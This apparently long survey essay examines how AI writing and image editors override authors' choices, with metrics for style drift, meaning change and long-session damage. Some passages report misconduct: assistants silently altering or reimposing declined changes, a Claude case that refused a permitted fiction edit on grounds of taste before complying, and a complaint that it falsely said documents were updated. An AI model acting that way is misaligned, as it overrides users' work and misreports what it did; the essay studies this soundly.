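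Another possible benchmark is how much human editors change. *Style as a Confound* (2026) uses records from a professional editing service for academic English, whose editors must preserve the author's meaning but may revise style. Their edits changed the length of a document by a median of only 6.5 words. But length is a poor measure of change, since the assistant that substituted 14 words in the ferry paragraph left its length the same.

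Translation gives a more direct comparison, since translators often revise someone else's draft. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human revisers altered 52.2% of the segments in the drafts they received. Language models revising human drafts altered between 87% and 99%. A segment with one new comma counts the same as one rewritten from scratch, so these figures don't measure how much the revisers changed each segment.

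### What happens to style

Even when writers haven't marked their choices and there is no minimal correction to compare against, researchers can still test whether editing changes many texts in the same way. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Each model revised each story three times, once to improve it while preserving its meaning, once simply to rewrite it, and once to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

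Van Nuenen then compared the 2,700 results with the originals on 13 markers of style, such as word length, commas, contractions and first-person pronouns. He expressed each change as Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a measure of how much the values vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These are the averages over the 13 markers, ignoring direction:

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
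| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

When asked to improve a story, all three models changed each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and commas increased by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which has the same meaning but makes the speaker sound like a different person.

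Asking the model to preserve the author's voice cut the average effect by 32%, but the markers still moved in the same direction as before in 85% of cases. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which GPT-5.4 and Claude shifted slightly in the opposite direction, as if overcorrecting.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The voice instruction more than halved the increase in emotional words, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10–15%. This finding is useful if it holds up, but contractions don't fit the pattern. The models had been removing those too, and the instruction largely stopped this.

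The instruction to preserve the writer's voice sometimes backfired. One storyteller wrote of feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness" after cheering up a stranger online. Claude wrote "genuinely, quietly happy" instead, then described happiness settling softly over a person. It seems to have read the instruction as a request to make the voice more pronounced.

Someone who asks a model to improve a story has asked for changes to its style, so the first two columns mostly show the models' default taste. The last column comes closer to measuring overrides, because there the user had asked the model to keep the voice. But none of the storytellers marked which choices mattered to them. A drop in contractions could include some that a writer chose carefully and many that nobody would miss, and van Nuenen notes that readers may not notice all of these shifts.

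In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether an edited text still identifies its author. They trained programs to recognise writers from their earlier work, then gave the programs new messages by the same people before and after an AI rewrite. On blog posts by 50 people, the program most sensitive to style named the right author 81.5% of the time before a heavy rewrite and 15% afterwards. The main rewriting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was very small, but GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini Flash model reduced accuracy nearly as much.

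Larger requests reduced accuracy much more. Malik and Awan's simpler program, which looks at short runs of letters and words, lost 38.5 percentage points of accuracy on the blogs after a heavy rewrite, but only 5 after a request to fix grammar and spelling. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped that program, but the style-sensitive one still lost most of what it relied on.

This test doesn't require writers to mark their text, but it can't show whether the lost features were choices, habits or mistakes. It also fails when the writer can be identified from the subject. On news articles, heavy rewriting barely affected the style-sensitive program's results, because each journalist covered a regular beat.

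Malik and Awan's results also show that estimates can be quite uncertain when the texts are clustered among few authors. They calculated intervals by resampling authors rather than individual texts. The loss of 66.5 points for the blogs had an interval of 58 to 74, while the loss of 52.5 points for workplace emails, written by only 20 people, had an interval of 31 to 71.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) complicates Van Nuenen's finding of a common drift in edited text. Its editing requests ranged from adding humour to saying the same thing in fewer words, which naturally pull style in different directions. Van Nuenen's three requests were all variations on "make this better". The drift he found may therefore be what models do when the user doesn't specify a direction. If so, a specific request would be the user's best protection against it.

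### What happens to meaning

Changes of style are a matter for the author's taste, but changes of meaning are more serious because they can attribute to the author something they didn't say. A test that adds the two together hides the changes of meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues set out to measure these changes in three studies.

In an initial experiment, 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They were randomly assigned to write either without an LLM (45 people) or with GPT-4o-mini available to use as they liked (55 people). In the second group, 28 used it lightly or not at all, mostly for information or advice, and the other 27 had it generate a large part of the essay. Compared with people who had no LLM, these heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. The share of their essays that took no side was also 69% higher.

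Yet the heavy users reported no less satisfaction with their essays. This is awkward for any company that judges its assistant by satisfaction ratings, because people can lose their voice, know that they have lost it, and still be content with the result. (They also didn't report less of a struggle, so the satisfaction wasn't simply relief.)

Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the LLM at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been more inclined to let the model write, which would produce neutral essays without the model changing anyone's mind. The group may also have been too small to show a modest difference in satisfaction. These people were having text written for them, so their ratings may not apply to someone who only wants a spelling check.

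The second study, which used the essays about self-driving cars, is closer to editing. Each of the 86 essays came with the student's own revision and the expert's feedback. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same first drafts under five instructions: make a general revision, make a "minimal" edit, edit the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand the essay.

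The models changed far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues used a score that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as they diverge. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which made the smallest changes of the three models, averaged 0.48 for general revisions.

The "minimal" edits changed the vocabulary even more, with averages from 0.57 to 0.62, probably because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." The paper's conclusion that models distort writing even when told to make minimal edits is therefore based on a prompt that limited only the length.

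The grammar edits are a better test of a narrow request, and they changed the essays much less. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. With one embedding model, the essays' embeddings shifted by about 0.01 after a request to fix only the grammar. When the prompt also included the expert's feedback, edits by GPT-5 mini and Gemini shifted them by 0.03 to 0.04, around three times as far. There were still serious errors, such as the reversed comparison between the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars, but much of the average shift seems to have come from the feedback.

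The third study compared 18,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, half of them classified by an automatic detector as written by people and half as written by LLMs. The LLM reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13) and discussed reproducibility more and clarity less. Nobody knows what the reviewers who used an LLM would have written themselves, so these differences don't show that an assistant altered anyone's opinion.

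Embeddings are an unreliable guide to meaning. Van Nuenen found that his stories and their rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He concluded that the models had mainly changed the form. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded from shifts in embeddings that the models had changed the meaning. Both studies used the small embedding model MiniLM among their tools.

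Neither conclusion is safe, because embeddings reflect a text's topic and wording as well as its claims. When Malik and Awan randomly shuffled the words of each message, the accuracy of a program that used MiniLM to recognise authors fell only from 38.5% to 36%. A measure so insensitive to word order could easily score "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and "the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" as nearly identical, because they contain exactly the same words, though their meanings differ.

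Simpler checks have similar gaps. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares rewrites by 23 LLM versions on four measures: embedding similarity, the share of numerals kept, the share of capitalised terms kept, and the change in length. An assistant could reverse who asked what in the ferry paragraph and still keep "Monday" and the word count. The two people who read rewrites for the study found subtler problems, such as lost details and undefined abbreviations. But only three of the 11 kinds of change they noted appeared in both readers' notes, so relying on one careful reader isn't enough either.

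Asking a language model whether the meaning has changed is better, but still unreliable. For *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), one researcher examined 30 edits to scientific papers that the main automatic checker had accepted and a model from another provider had rejected. Thirteen were invalid and one was uncertain. The checker's overall error rate would be much lower, since these were all disputed cases, but the second model did catch errors that the checker had missed.

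The author is again the best judge of whether an edit overrides a choice. For each change, authors can say whether the text still reads the way they wanted and, separately, whether it still says what they meant. Changing "quay" to "dock" might fail only the first test, while changing "asked" to "wondered" fails the second.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it misses |
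| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Works with the author's marks | Choices the author forgot to mark, and changes of meaning elsewhere |
| Silent override rate | The same, plus the assistant's message | Overrides the assistant reports |
| Excess edit | A known smallest fix | Which of the extra changes mattered |
| Precision and recall | Corrections by people | Good corrections the annotators didn't make, and choices they "corrected" |
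| Style markers | Many texts, before and after | What happened to any particular choice |
| Recognising the author | Many earlier texts by each author | Whether a lost feature was a choice, a habit or a mistake |
| Embedding similarity | Only the two texts | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Satisfaction ratings | Only the user's opinion | Changes the user didn't notice or didn't mind |

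The override rate and the excess edit make a good pair because their weaknesses are different. The excess edit detects an assistant that leaves the marked oddities alone but swaps words everywhere else, and the override rate detects one that makes only a few small changes, all to things the author cared about. Checking whether the planted misspellings were fixed also detects an assistant that does nothing. Measures that take less work, such as style markers, are still useful for watching a product from week to week, when nobody can ask 20 authors to judge every new version. All of these measures describe a single edit, so they can miss small changes that add up over a long session.

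The published figures are also getting old. Van Nuenen ran his tests in March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues used small models that were cheaper even then, and the code study stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three on models released since the middle of 2026. (AlShikh's count of unflagged changes does cover newer models, but in business documents.)

With extended reasoning, the average excess in *When Models Edit Too Much* fell from 0.438 for GPT-5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.4 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5. It rose slightly between Claude releases, from 0.060 for Opus 4.6 to 0.075 for Opus 4.7. Guessing a newer model's excess from these trends would be risky, so anyone choosing an assistant for writers today would have to run the test again on the model they plan to use.

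## Measuring drift in images and long sessions

The override rate works for images as well as text. A designer can mark a poster's muted palette and off-centre title as choices, then check whether an edit keeps them. But an image model may slightly change every pixel, so researchers usually measure preservation instead, by comparing everything outside the requested edit before and after.

The simplest way is to compare pixels. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

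PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the old and new pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, so a higher PSNR means less change. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured PSNR for 1,053 edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, using masks that people had drawn around the area each edit should change. Outside the masks, PSNR averaged 12.1 dB after one edit, which is a typical difference of about a quarter of the range from black to white. When the researchers fed the outputs back into the editor for further attempts, the average fell to 9.9 dB, or about a third of the range.

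These figures depend heavily on the test's settings. On a subset of 160 edits, the same model scored 12.2 dB with images 512 pixels square and 22.3 dB at 1,024, the size it handles best.

PSNR also treats all differences of the same size alike. If a model moves the whole picture a few pixels to the left, the score can drop sharply although nobody would notice the change. A uniform colour shift of 0.05 scores 26 dB, which is higher than every average above, but it may be the only change that matters to a designer who chose a muted palette.

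A second way is to compare learned features, which work like embeddings but for pictures. Two pictures of the same fox get similar features even if the fox has moved slightly. But features can miss matters of taste, such as a change of palette, because developers often train the networks that produce them to treat recoloured copies of a picture as equivalent.

Researchers can also show both pictures to a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and prompt it to score the unrequested changes. The model can ignore a three-pixel shift and detect a new face, but a score from 1 to 5 captures few small differences.

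### Shadows and reflections

To measure change "outside the edit", a tester has to decide where the edit ends. Jiang and colleagues give the example of replacing a lamp. The new lamp casts a different shadow and may appear in a mirror, so pixels well away from the lamp have to change too. A strict measure would count the new shadow as damage, and an editor that left the old lamp's shadow on the wall would get a better score.

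ConserveEdit, a system for controlling an image editor, allows changes in the target area and a "halo" around it, then pastes the original pixels back everywhere else. In the experiments, the halo was only 8 pixels wide, too narrow for a shadow that falls across a floor. A much wider halo could include a face or caption that the user wants to keep.

ConserveEdit deals with this by testing faces and text separately. When a program drew the masks, pasting back the original pixels still left a protected face or piece of text altered in 48% of edits. With the separate tests, that fell to 2%. Even then, only 53% of edits made the requested change and left the protected content alone.

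The tests have to be separate because a single combined score lets a good edit pay for damage elsewhere. Suppose a tester accepts an edit if it raises

f − λD,

where f is progress on the request, D is drift in the protected content, and λ is how heavily drift counts. Set λ to 10, and say that a good edit must gain at least 0.02 in f and keep D at or below 0.02. An edit that gains 0.6 with a drift of 0.05 raises the score by 0.1, so the tester accepts it despite the excessive drift. One that gains 0.1 with a drift of 0.015 lowers the score by 0.05, so the tester rejects it although it's fine. Jiang and colleagues prove that no fixed λ avoids both mistakes.

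They also compare every new version with the original picture, not the previous version. Otherwise ten edits could each pass the check with a drift of 0.02 and together add up to 0.2.

### Ten edits in a row

Most tests of repeated image editing stop after three to five edits, which may be too few for small changes to add up. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test with ten edits per sequence. It has 252 sequences, each starting from a real photograph. Every edit changes one thing locally, such as an object's colour or position, and each sequence includes one or two objects that no instruction mentions. The test excludes global edits, such as turning the picture sepia, because they leave nothing in the picture that should match the original.

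They used the test to evaluate ACEdit, a version of the image editor FLUX.2 klein that they had trained on sequences of its own edits. They compared it with the base model without this training, three add-ons for that model (Emu Edit, VAE-LFA and FreqEdit), and another trained editor, MT-OPSD. A vision-language model, Gemma 4, scored the tenth picture on consistency (the absence of unrequested changes) and on how well it followed the instructions. The background distance measures how much learned features differ outside all the edited objects, so lower is better.

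| Editor | Consistency (1–5) | Background distance | Following instructions (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACEdit | 3.85 | 0.254 | 3.38 |
| Base model | 3.03 | 0.351 | 3.31 |
| Base model with Emu Edit | 3.32 | 0.264 | 3.29 |
| Base model with FreqEdit | 3.18 | 0.331 | 3.39 |
| Base model with VAE-LFA | 3.04 | 0.313 | 3.32 |
| MT-OPSD | 1.29 | 0.455 | 3.16 |
| ACEdit variant that also sees the original photograph | 4.08 | 0.230 | 2.80 |

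ACEdit preserved the pictures better than its rivals without following instructions any less well. (The comparison with MT-OPSD is less direct, because it uses a different base model, which scored only 1.08, and ran at a lower resolution.)

The variant in the last row scored highest for consistency partly because it undid the user's earlier edits. In one sequence, the user's third edit changed a blue stool to yellow, but by the sixth edit it was blue again. A ball the user had changed from red to green was red again two edits later. A score that rewards resemblance to the original can reward these reversals, even though they override the user's choices.

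The standard ACEdit, too, sometimes undoes an earlier edit. In one example, the instruction "Make the hiker smile" also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. A test of long sessions should therefore recheck every earlier edit at the end and compare the rest of the picture with the original.

Dorfman and colleagues also demonstrate drift with a simpler request, "keep the image as is". The right output is an identical picture, so the tester doesn't have to define a boundary or allow for shadows. In their examples, the base model gradually lost the fine texture of an animal's fur and shifted the colours.

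### Telling a requested change from a stray one

A checklist can show which requirement an editing model missed. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents WeGenEditBench, a set of 2,740 image-editing tasks, each with its own checklist. The researchers prepare the checklist from the request and the source picture before any model attempts the task, and use the same list for every model. The items cover both the requested changes and what should stay the same. A vision-language model must give a reason and a deduction for each item before giving an overall score.

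In one task, a model turned a pair of boots silver but left a ceramic ornament, which it should also have changed, as it was. Nothing else in the picture had changed and it looked good, so the model got 5 out of 5 for preservation and for visual quality. It got only 2 for the requested changes, and 0 on a check specific to this kind of task because the materials' shine didn't match. The overall score was

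0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 − (5 − 0)/4 = 1.95.

The same method would work for the muted poster whose designer asked only for a new date:

| Checklist item | Type | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The date reads "14 June" | Requested change | Pass |
| The new date is in the same typeface as the old one | Requested change | Pass |
| The title and venue are unchanged | Preservation | Pass |
| The colours are as muted as before | Preservation | Fail |

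If the designer supplies the preservation items by marking choices in advance, the share that fail is the override rate.

Many pictures with high overall scores still fail on individual items. Among 644 pictures by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that scored at least 4 out of 5 overall, 48.9% had at least one item that scored 2 or less. A model can also score high on preservation by changing too little. HunyuanImage 3.0 had the highest preservation score of the 15 configurations, at 4.18 compared with 4.05 for GPT-Image-2. But on requests to change what people were doing, it scored 3.64 for making the requested changes, while GPT-Image-2 scored 4.38.

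Human experts checked only a tenth of the tasks, so most of these results depend on one model's judgement. A checklist also misses stray changes that none of its items cover.

### Damage to documents over long sessions

Text also drifts over long sessions. The largest test so far is the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which covers 52 kinds of document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and fiction. Laban and colleagues ran it on 19 models and found that basic editing tools didn't reduce damage.

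The test uses tasks that a model can reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison. Each test consists of ten such round trips with various tasks, or 20 edits.

By the end, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The damage came from repeatedly rewriting the document, not from losing track of a long conversation, since every edit took place in a new session.

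About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each destroyed at least a tenth of the document's value, while many others did almost no harm. A user who checks the first few edits and finds no damage may therefore be wrong to trust the rest.

DELEGATE-52 measures damage rather than taste. Its scoring program for recipes, for instance, penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter but ignores one from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, confirms that the scores are meant to ignore differences in formatting and style. It also describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that real products often add checks that the test left out.

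There don't seem to be any published results for newer models. They probably do better, since the score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. Image models did much worse. In a small version of the test, the best of nine retained about 30% after 20 edits.

A tester could adapt the method to aesthetic choices by asking an assistant to put the ferry paragraph into the present tense and then back into the past, ten times. Neither request involves changing the eight oddities, so the tester can count how many are left after each round trip. If "Gulls." becomes "Gulls cried overhead." on the third trip and never changes back, comparing the ninth and tenth versions would not reveal the change.

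### Counting persistent steering

Persistent steering needs its own measures, because a change that comes back after the user has declined it is worse than the same change made once. One measure is the *return rate*:

return rate = declined changes that came back / declined changes that could have come back

A declined change had a chance to return if the assistant later rewrote the passage or commented on it. Suppose the author declines ten changes to the ferry paragraph, then makes 20 unrelated requests, such as asking for a synonym for "quay". If the assistant rewrites the whole paragraph each time and three of the ten declined changes reappear, the return rate is 30%.

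The tester has to decide what counts as the same change. "Gulls wheeled overhead." should probably count as a return of "Gulls cried overhead.", because the author had rejected a full sentence and not just the verb. The tester should also record changes to the draft, which are overrides, separately from suggestions in a message, which are only nagging. A suggestion shouldn't count at all if the author has asked for a second opinion.

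To check whether the user's refusal had any effect, the tester runs a comparison session with the same draft and the same 20 requests, but without any refusals. If crying gulls appear overhead just as often in both sessions, the assistant is ignoring the refusal.

More gradual steering needs a different test, because the user may never have declined anything. The tester can make 20 neutral requests and record whether the average sentence got longer or shorter after each one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 20 would go the same way only about 1% of the time. The requests must be neutral because a user who keeps asking for more detail is causing the drift themselves.

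### How long an instruction holds

Users also give instructions that should last for the whole session, such as "never use semicolons". Even a small chance of breaking one adds up. If the assistant breaks it with probability 0.03 at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 turns is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

To keep that chance below 5%, the assistant could break the instruction in at most about 0.26% of turns. A tester would need nearly 1,200 turns without a breach to show this with 95% confidence.

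However, turns are rarely independent. Suppose that in one session out of ten the assistant misunderstands the instruction and breaks it on 30% of turns, but never breaks it in the other nine. The average is still 3% per turn, but only about 10% of sessions contain a breach.

In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 caused a serious loss in 13.9% of first round trips. If every later trip carried the same independent risk, 78% of its test runs would have had at least one serious loss after ten trips. The actual figure was 55%, probably because some documents and tasks were much harder than others. Dependence between edits can also increase errors. A semicolon left in the draft becomes part of the text the model imitates, which could make another more likely.

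It's therefore better to count unbroken sessions directly than to calculate them from an average. The tester also has to allow for sessions that end early. Say that the assistant breaks the instruction within the first ten turns in 10 of 100 sessions, and another 40 sessions end after turn ten without a breach. If it breaks the instruction in 10 of the remaining 50 over the next ten turns, the estimated share of sessions that last 20 turns unbroken is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting 20 breaches in 100 sessions would give 80%, because it treats the 40 sessions that ended early as if they had lasted 20 turns unbroken.

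### ChatGPT's em dashes

The best-known example of a style instruction that a model didn't follow is the request to avoid em dashes, the long dashes that many models use heavily. ChatGPT long kept using them even when people asked it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a fix for users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, the standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. The fix didn't change ChatGPT's default style. In the post, reproduced by Digital Trends, Altman wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". OpenAI's own statement was more cautious, saying only that ChatGPT was now "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions ruled them out, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*.

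In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) tested how well style bans work. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first with no style instruction, then with a ban on headings, lists and other formatting, and finally with a ban on em dashes as well.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
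| No formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No formatting or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when told to use no em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more than the average of 3.23 per 1,000 words in eight published essays by people. When asked for 5,000 words, it used 6.97 per 1,000. The two newer models used none.

Claude Opus 4.6 also nearly stopped using em dashes when the instruction mentioned only formatting. That would suit many users, but not a writer who likes em dashes and only wanted to avoid bullet points.

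Freeburg's tests ran from February to March 2026 and used single requests sent directly to the models, not ChatGPT's custom instructions. They show that some models can follow a ban on em dashes for the length of an essay, but they didn't measure how long a ban lasts over a conversation with many edits. In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (June 2026), Drucker still described ChatGPT and Claude as using the dash in place of commas and semicolons. Freeburg's results suggest that this depends on the model, since GPT-5.4's essays had fewer em dashes by default than the average human essay.

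The ban on em dashes probably works much better than it did before November 2025, but it's unclear how reliably it works in ChatGPT today. A tester could find out by setting the custom instruction, running a few hundred sessions of 20 edits each, and counting how many sessions contain a new em dash. Half of the drafts should already include em dashes that the author wants to keep, with an instruction to add no more, because deleting those also overrides the author's choice.

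## Finding out how users interpret overrides

An override rate shows how often an assistant changes what a user chose, but users react to what they think the change means. Suppose the author of the ferry paragraph asks for spelling corrections and later notices that "Gulls." has become "Gulls cried overhead." The author could explain this in at least four ways:

| Reading | What the author thinks | What the author might do next |
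| --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | "It garbled that line." | Run the request again |
| Misunderstanding | "It thought I wanted a polish." | Reword the request |
| Judgement on competence | "It thinks I can't write a sentence." | Defend the fragment, or lose confidence in it |
| Aim | "It wants everyone to write like this", or "The company does." | Stop trusting the assistant |

The last column is guesswork, but a wrong reading can waste the author's time. For example, rewording the request won't help if the assistant understood it the first time. The readings can also overlap, as when an author thinks the assistant misunderstood because its maker trained it to polish everything.

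### YouTube's altered Shorts

In 2025, YouTube altered some of the short videos, called Shorts, that people had uploaded, without telling them. This differs from an assistant's edit because the platform processed the videos automatically, the creators hadn't requested an edit, and there was no conversation in which YouTube could have reported one. But the changes affected finished work, and several of the creators publicly explained how they interpreted the changes.

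Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reports that viewers had begun to suspect something by June. The changes were small. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent*, relaying a BBC report, describes sharper wrinkles in clothes, skin that looked smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped.

Rick Beato, a music educator with more than five million subscribers, noticed that his hair looked strange in a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready. He almost seemed to be wearing makeup, and at first he thought he was imagining it, he said in a post quoted in Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent*. His friend Rhett Shull, a guitarist who also has a channel, compared the YouTube and Instagram versions of one of his own videos and found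 that the YouTube version had "an oil painting effect" on his face.

The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) gives the clearest example of a lost aesthetic choice. It quotes Mr. Bravo, an artist who runs his videos through a VCR to give them the grainy, washed-out look of 1980s tape. He complained that YouTube's version looked "completely different" from what he had uploaded. Software that removes noise will treat that grain as a defect, however much work went into it.

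Shull worried that the change might lead his viewers to conclude that he was using AI to make his videos, that the videos were deepfakes, or that he was "cutting corners somehow". Viewers who have never seen the original have no reason to suspect that the platform altered it. Shull himself said he would have thought an altered Short from the comedy duo Rhett & Link was AI-generated if he had come across it while scrolling.

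YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, described the processing as an experiment on select Shorts. He wrote that it used "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur videos, remove noise and improve clarity, much as a smartphone does during recording. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that it didn't involve generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that machine learning is a kind of AI and that the wording looked like an attempt to obscure this. The smartphone comparison is also weak. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out that a phone processes the picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube changed videos that their creators had already approved.

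The argument about terminology didn't settle why YouTube wanted Shorts to look like this, and some people suggested a motive. One commenter wrote that YouTube was training the audience "to get used to the AI look". This was plausible because YouTube was promoting its own AI video tools at the time, but nobody produced any evidence beyond the timing. Beato was much more forgiving. He said that YouTube is always experimenting and that he had nothing bad to say about a company that had changed his life. People who knew about the same processing disagreed about what it meant, and their existing opinions of the company probably influenced them a lot.

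On 26 August 2025, Ritchie said that YouTube was working on an opt-out. That October, YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* announced that the company would use AI to raise the resolution of some older and low-quality uploads, keep the originals, and let creators opt out. Android Authority (2025) reported that this would also apply on phones and in web browsers.

YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* now describes a channel setting with one box for visual enhancements, including changes to brightness, colour and sharpness, and another for audio. The page doesn't mention Shorts or the 2025 experiment, so it's unclear whether this is the opt-out that Ritchie promised, though it seems to cover the same kind of change. Creators can access the setting only on a computer, and it affects only future uploads. An artist like Mr. Bravo can now refuse such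 changes if he knows the setting exists.

### A "manipulative" writing partner

Users can at least ask an assistant for an explanation, but the explanation may make matters worse. In the blog post *Claude AI the manipulative writing partner*, a fiction writer describes asking Claude to add a detail to a scene where a swordsman humiliates a woman by slashing her clothes. Claude replied that it would "prefer not to" because the scene might feel gratuitous, and suggested four other ways to show the man's power. The writer objected that a tool shouldn't try to persuade its user to write differently, and told Claude to say so plainly if it had hit a censorship limit. Claude apologised and made the edit.

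The writer concluded that Claude was "trying to train me into doing something else". One short exchange can't show whether that was true, or how often other users feel the same way. The scene was also suggestive and the writer suspected a content rule, so the dispute wasn't purely about taste.

Still, Claude's reply understandably looked like manipulation, because it gave a matter of taste as its reason and then dropped the objection as soon as the writer challenged it. Claude should have made the edit if it only had an opinion about it, and kept objecting if a real rule applied. The writer had found flat refusals from other assistants easier to accept because those assistants were open about the limit. The writer suggests that Claude could instead have asked whether the detail suited the tone of the scene, and then added it.

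The same post ends with a complaint that Claude sometimes says it has updated the document properly when it hasn't. A false report is arguably worse than an openly stated preference, but the writer treats it as a nuisance and calls only the preference "manipulative".

### Unasked help and self-threat

Users may also take unwanted help as a comment on their ability. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on *self-threat*, the feeling that something has harmed one's good opinion of oneself. Full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario and imagined themselves in it.

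In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They either asked for help or saw a pop-up message offering it, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In the second, 571 people read about PPointAI, an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Depending on the version they read, it helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or announced that it had taken the liberty of drafting the presentation.

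Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and "I would allow this helper to assist me". These are the average scores:

| | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked Taylor | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Asked ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Taylor offered, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT offered, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Asked PPointAI | 2.47 | 5.38 |
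| PPointAI offered, unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI made a draft, unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the size of the effect depended on the helper. Cohen's d, calculated from the averages and their spread, is about 0.81 for Taylor and 0.24 for ChatGPT. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because people found its help more threatening than Taylor's when they had asked for it. When they hadn't asked, the two helpers didn't differ significantly. The paper's abstract says that AI help was more threatening than human help, but this is true only of requested help.

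In the second experiment, asking permission first didn't significantly reduce how threatening unasked help felt (d was about 0.35 for the offer and 0.29 for the finished draft). Asking is still better because an offer leaves the user's work unchanged, but builders shouldn't expect a pop-up with a "No thanks" button to feel harmless.

People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and less likely to expect to use the tool again. Harari and Amir conclude that unasked help puts people off because it makes them feel threatened. That's plausible, but they varied the kind of help, not the threat, so something else about unasked help could have caused both the feeling of threat and the reluctance.

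They also suggest ways to soften help the user didn't ask for, such as saying "Here are some ideas to build on your draft" or praising the user's writing before making the suggestion. They didn't test either one. The first seems harmless, but the second would be flattery unless the assistant meant the praise.

These results apply more to unrequested improvements than to overrides, because nobody in the scenarios lost anything they had made. The effect could be stronger in creative work. Harari's earlier research with human helpers found that unrequested help threatens people most in tasks that matter to their identity, and the paper suggests that someone might welcome such help in cooking but not in writing.

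The self-threat score also doesn't show whether people thought the helper doubted their competence. Someone can start to doubt their own competence without thinking that the helper doubts it, so the study supports the "judgement on competence" reading only indirectly.

### Error, insistence and hidden agendas

How people interpret an AI's intentions seems to depend on what it did. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them seven invented conversations with an AI. In one, the AI recommends a hotel inside a volcano and a rare species of flying dog to a person planning a holiday in Hawaii. Fifteen of the 28 called this bad behaviour, four called it good, and the rest were undecided or amused.

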